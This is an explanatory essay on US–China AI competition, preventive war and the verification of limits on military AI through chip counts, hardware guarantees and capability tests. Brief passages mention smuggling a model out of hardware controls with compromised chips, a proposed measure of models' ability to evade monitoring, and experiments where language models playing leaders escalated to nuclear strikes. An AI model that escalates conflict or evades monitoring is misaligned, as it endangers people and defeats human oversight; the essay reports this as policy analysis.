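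Most advanced American AI belongs to companies, and a government's promise may not seem to cover them. Patell and Guest expect foreign governments to see these companies as closely connected to the state. They cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

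Critics may also ask why the United States should give anything up for its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that restraint would serve the country's own interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for it even if it won. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, whom they quote, are more pessimistic and write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them."

Even a sincere signal can be misread. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation wasn't about AI, but outsiders would be able to see even less in a crisis over AI.

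### A race in which nobody can attack

A RAND study uses a mathematical model to compare strategies in the race to AGI. Each country chooses whether to accelerate, weighing the benefit of reaching AGI first against the technology's risks. RAND's newsletter summary compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if they cooperated.

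The payoffs in this table are invented to illustrate the problem. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **The United States accelerates** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains 2 by accelerating, and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get 3, although each would get 6 if both held back. If each government comes to believe that accelerating would cause accidents or other harm that lowers its payoff by 3, both do better to hold back, whatever the other does. The study finds that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma, but need not be one if the two governments think the dangers outweigh the advantage of being first.

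A country in this model can't stop its rival by force. Adding that option could make restraint more attractive. If China had an even chance of sabotaging an American project and reducing its payoff from 8 to 2, accelerating alone would be worth only 5 to the United States, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. MAIM is meant to work this way. But the option to attack also makes war possible, and a model limited to acceleration and restraint can't show how likely war is.

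Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and works out what each side would most likely do in each. Root then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. These dangers could create conditions for the rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. Like the RAND model, Root's analysis suggests that shared fear of the technology can make restraint easier. Both results depend on how the modelers expect leaders to value each outcome.

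### Reasons to expect an attack, and reasons not to

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find reasons both to expect an attack and to doubt one. One reason for doubt is that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker also might not be able to eliminate the rival's program, especially with cyberattacks alone. Finally, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

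But states have fought preventive wars before, and the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again, especially if they saw the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the sketch, such evidence could raise q within weeks, while the expected losses from attacking stayed the same.

AI is also hard to count, so two governments can look at the same rival and disagree about how far ahead it is. Each might enter a confrontation thinking it is likely to win, perhaps without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems.

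A war might also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States already have other reasons to fight over the island, and an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. Such a war seems easier to imagine than a missile attack on a data center in Texas, because leaders could start it without believing in superintelligence.

Skepticism about superintelligence is an unreliable protection against war, since it can disappear after one impressive demonstration. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to attack but may also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

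### What did leaders say in 2026?

American officials now talk openly about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The government website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". On their face, these statements come close to the belief Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, that the first state to succeed will gain a lasting and decisive lead.

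However, the official use of "super intelligence" is misleading. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed that September, tells agencies to call AI by this name and gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The term therefore covers ordinary AI as well as the vastly superhuman kind that Hendrycks and colleagues mean. According to the government website, the winner will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Losing these advantages would hurt a country but wouldn't leave it at its rival's mercy.

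Military policy is also more modest than the slogans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June memorandum about AI in national security emphasizes adopting AI faster and making sure people can steer and control it.

China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This is ambitious, but it doesn't suggest that Chinese leaders expect AI to decide whether their country survives. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the Chinese government said that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. According to the American account, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for discussing incidents.

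None of these statements shows that leaders think they could destroy a rival's AI program without unacceptable consequences, and Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to attack only if they also believe this. But public statements are weak evidence of what leaders think, because a president might exaggerate the benefits of winning to gain support for the AI industry, or might keep quiet about considering an attack.

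The incident channel could reduce one of the risks of covert sabotage. If an American AI damaged a Chinese network by accident, or a Chinese training run failed for no obvious reason, the two governments could use it to ask each other what had happened. As Lonergan points out, the agreement includes no means of verification, so each would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

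## Can limits on military AI be agreed and checked?

Governments can keep a limit on a technology only if each can see whether the others are cheating and can accept what inspectors would learn about its own programs. Very large AI training runs come closest to meeting both conditions, because they need buildings full of chips. But a limit on them would miss much of military AI, since a finished model can run on far fewer chips than training it required. The table applies both conditions to four things a treaty could limit.

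| What the treaty limits | Can others see cheating? | What does looking give away? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Often, if a run needs tens of thousands of chips | How much computing power a state has, where it is and how its laboratories work |
| What a model can do | Only if the owner submits the right model for testing | Little about the model's design, but perhaps a military skill |
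| Particular weapons | The vehicle, usually. The software inside it, rarely | Targeting methods and weak points |
| Particular uses, such as nuclear launch decisions | Hardly ever before the event | A state's most secret communications |

### Keeping military AI recognizable

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses look alike and inspections reveal too much other information. They therefore reject the popular idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Unlike a nuclear inspector, someone checking what an AI model is for might need its algorithms, training data and details of how the army and industry use it.

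They also expect AI to push other weapons toward the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a robotic cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. A network of crop-monitoring drones could become a reconnaissance swarm after a software change, perhaps within hours.

New technology doesn't always have this effect. Vaynman and Volpe point out that stealth made military aircraft easier to tell from civilian ones, while digital computing made the two harder to distinguish. Policy matters too. The superpowers made their missiles easier to tell from space rockets by moving the missiles into silos.

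Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run these systems on special chips, or require them to output reasons that a person can audit. A country that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to accept the same rules.

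Companies would have to take part because they build most of the technology, and Vaynman and Volpe expect them to do so out of self-interest. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and major retailers insist on it. American chemical companies joined the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Under the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that fund wars off the market, customs agencies give diamond companies help that the companies could never replace themselves. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could likewise help pay for compliance and reward companies that follow the rules.

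The wood comparison also shows a weakness in the plan, because buyers of certified wood want the label, while an army may prefer that rivals not recognize its AI. A watermark identifies only systems whose owners add it. To find an unmarked military model, inspectors would have to search civilian companies and data centers, which is the intrusion the cartel was supposed to avoid.

Military customers also have less influence over AI companies than they had over early chipmakers. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) notes that Fairchild Semiconductor got as much as 95 percent of its revenue from the military and NASA, while today's leading AI companies earn most of theirs from civilians.

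Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel can work only if the gains from cheating are both small and short-lived. They also assume that the first state to develop AGI, which they define as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, can't use it to eliminate its rivals. In the earlier inspection example, a state gained 4 by cheating undetected and lost 1 if caught, so inspectors had to catch 80 percent of violations. If reaching AGI first by cheating gained it 99, they would have to catch 99 percent. The cartel is therefore least useful in the kind of race that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

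### How the picture changes from training to deployment

Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology, but an outsider can examine it at several stages. In a paper on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), Hickey rates how easy it is to tell military from civilian use at each stage. Hickey worked at OpenAI when the paper came out.

| Stage | What an outsider examines | How easy it is to recognize military use |
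|---|---|---|
| Before training | Algorithms | Very hard |
| | Data | Hard |
| | Computing power | Hard to moderate |
| After training | The model's abilities | Harder as models become more general |
| Built into a system | Software | Moderate |
| | Hardware | Easy |
| In use | How and where people use it | Easier if armed forces use specialized versions |

The same chips can be used for climate modeling or war planning. A company can use a general model to answer customers' questions, and an intelligence agency can use the same model to sort intercepted messages. Fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on selected data, can adapt a civilian model for military work at little cost. Inspectors can learn more about the owner's purpose from the fine-tuning data than from the vast, general data used in the initial training, but a state would have good reason to keep the fine-tuning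 data secret.

An AI model's purpose is clearer when it controls a particular machine. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed a plan to rely on Aegis because it could do little against Russia's long-range missiles. A more general AI model that tracks medium-range missiles might also be able to track long-range ones, but the interceptor would still need the speed to reach them. The need for speed is only a limited reassurance, since later versions of the interceptors became fast enough to worry Russian planners.

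Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. But inspectors who examine a missile would struggle to confirm which model it uses, because its owner can change the software after they leave. They would also get a close look at a working weapon. At a data center, inspectors would learn less about a model's purpose, but they could count the chips without going near a missile.

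### Counting chips

A company training a leading model needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. Satellites can spot the data centers that house the chips. Hickey adds that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. Inspectors could track the machines to the chip factories, and the chips from there to the data centers.

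*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a treaty that would use this kind of accounting. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter secretly. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and could ask to visit if the numbers didn't match. The treaty would give each government warning of what the other was building without limiting the size of training runs, which may make it easier to agree on.

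Small errors in the chip count need not ruin such a treaty. Suppose a run at the threshold takes 100,000 chips three months. A state that hid 5,000 chips from the inspectors would need 60 months for the same run. To cheat quickly, it would have to hide far more, and a hidden cluster of 50,000 chips is much easier to find.

The inspectors would also learn things unrelated to cheating. To check the size of a run, they might ask how the chips are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that the answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do national security work. AI makes the problem worse, because software that can find an undeclared run in the records might also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments. A government also has to consider what better software will extract from the same records in five years. Better monitoring could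 therefore lead governments to share less data.

Limiting only the computing power that goes into improving AI is harder still. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work counts as improving AI, so that companies can't escape the limit by relabeling what they do. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Inspectors would then hardly need to check what each chip was doing, but the limit would also restrict safety research and ordinary products.

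Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley notes, neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a treaty on AI training could similarly demand another inspection each time someone thought of a new way to cheat.

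### Chips that report on themselves

The records would reveal less if each AI chip could certify that it had taken no part in a run above the limit. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes giving each chip a second processor that monitors its work, in a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could certify the chip's compliance without revealing the model or its data. It could also block work that broke the rules.

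Each country would worry that the other had built in a secret way around the controls. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device would lock if the two disagreed. They also want international staff in the factories and random tests of finished devices. If testers examine one device in a thousand, the chance that they pick at least one of *n* compromised devices is

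1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Random tests are therefore good at catching a state that tampers with enough chips to train a large model, but nearly useless for finding a single doctored device. Aarne and Petrie say one such device could be enough to smuggle a finished model out of the controlled system, so other checks would have to catch that.

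A guarantee also covers only the chips that have it, so inspectors would need to register the powerful chips that companies already own and look for factories making unregistered ones. These guarantees are still a proposal, and nobody has shown that they could withstand years of attack by a major intelligence agency. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but it is still unknown whether this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

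### What a count of chips misses

Even a perfect count of chips would become less informative as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. Without adding any chips for inspectors to detect, the state with 5,000 hidden chips, which first needed 60 months, would need 20 months after one year of progress, about seven after two, and just over two after three.

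This matters less if the treaty is meant to warn each side that the other is racing ahead, since the state with 100,000 declared chips would benefit from the same discoveries. But if the treaty is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to disable a power grid, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary companies under inspection.

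A company can also improve a model's answers after training by using more computing time on each problem. Daley cites this as a reason training runs can't be a permanent measure of capability.

Many weapons would escape a chip treaty. A drone that recognizes trucks, for example, doesn't need a frontier model. Hickey notes that durability and reliability usually matter more than top speed in chips for military equipment, and expects militaries to keep using older chip designs in the field. A treaty covering those older chips would have to cover much of the electronics industry.

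Inspectors also learn little from chip accounting about what happens to a finished model. Its weights fit in a file that a spy or an officer can copy. If inspectors discover an illegal training run only after someone has copied the weights, they can report the violation but can't undo it. Hardware-enabled guarantees could also restrict how people run a model, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that someone with a few compromised chips could still break those restrictions on a small scale.

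### Limiting what a model can do

A limit on capability would be meant to close these gaps by testing the model itself. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman said that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether that criticism is fair depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough.

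The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measures, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

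Perplexity does fairly well on the second test. An inspector needs only the probabilities that a model gives to a piece of text, which show little about how the company built the model. But the trend in perplexity is commercially sensitive, and companies rarely publish it.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. The second model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70, although it is no better than the first. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models would look too close to a limit for this reason. Dividing by the number of characters would solve the problem, but the companies would also have to use the same test passage and make sure that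 none of their models had trained on it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it measures a model after the first stage of training, so it misses everything the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives figures from the reply. The capability index combines results from many tests, with higher scores being better.

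| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. According to oaoage, the other two objections are that developers can change the number by adjusting the training or the test's format, and that a limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Navies made a similar shift when the Washington treaty limited battleships and they built cruisers. Kaplan still wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and would add others, including one of a model's ability to evade monitoring.

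These measures are proposals between American companies, and neither side claims they would bind China or an army. They would also fail the first test if a developer submitted one model and secretly trained another. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has a comparable physical test for what an AI model might do.

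Hickey suggests that governments could let each other run tests on their models, much as the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory. A test can reveal an ability without revealing how the developer produced it, but some abilities are themselves secret. For example, a state whose model can find mobile nuclear launchers won't want its rival to know that.

Anthropic's experience with outside evaluators suggests how difficult it could be to check limits on military AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to let them check figures such as how it divides its computing power. It also gave evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence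 that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The evaluators still saw that evidence, but rival governments would probably be less willing to show each other such material.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Diplomats have spent more time on particular weapons and uses than on computing power. Since 2017, a group of government experts in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The group meets under a UN treaty on conventional weapons and works by consensus, so one country can block a result. Its latest mandate was to draft the elements of an agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In late 2025, more than 150 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to continue the work, but the United States and Russia voted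 against. No treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would be very hard to check. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software change can turn one into the other. Inspectors who read the software would learn how the drone finds its targets and therefore how to fool it. Each drone could keep a sealed record of who approved each attack, which investigators could open after a disputed strike, but the army would have to preserve the record and hand it over. Limits on the size, range or number of armed drones would be easier and less intrusive to verify, but they would also restrict drones with human pilots, which armies now rely on heavily.

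Governments have made more progress on promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, perhaps because these promises require less of them. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not made a comparable public commitment. None of these statements provides for inspections, and it is hard to imagine any government letting a rival examine the network that carries its launch orders.

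The promise may hold anyway, because most leaders have little to gain by breaking it and don't want software to start a nuclear war. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national leaders and sometimes escalated suddenly, in rare cases to nuclear strikes. The temptation to break the promise is greatest for a state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. That state would also have the strongest reason to refuse inspections.

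The statements also leave room for AI to influence a launch decision. The three Western governments promised human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the decision as well as carrying it out, but the 2024 Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command and control to a joint command network in which AI analyzes incoming information for commanders. A president could personally order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, without violating the Biden–Xi statement.
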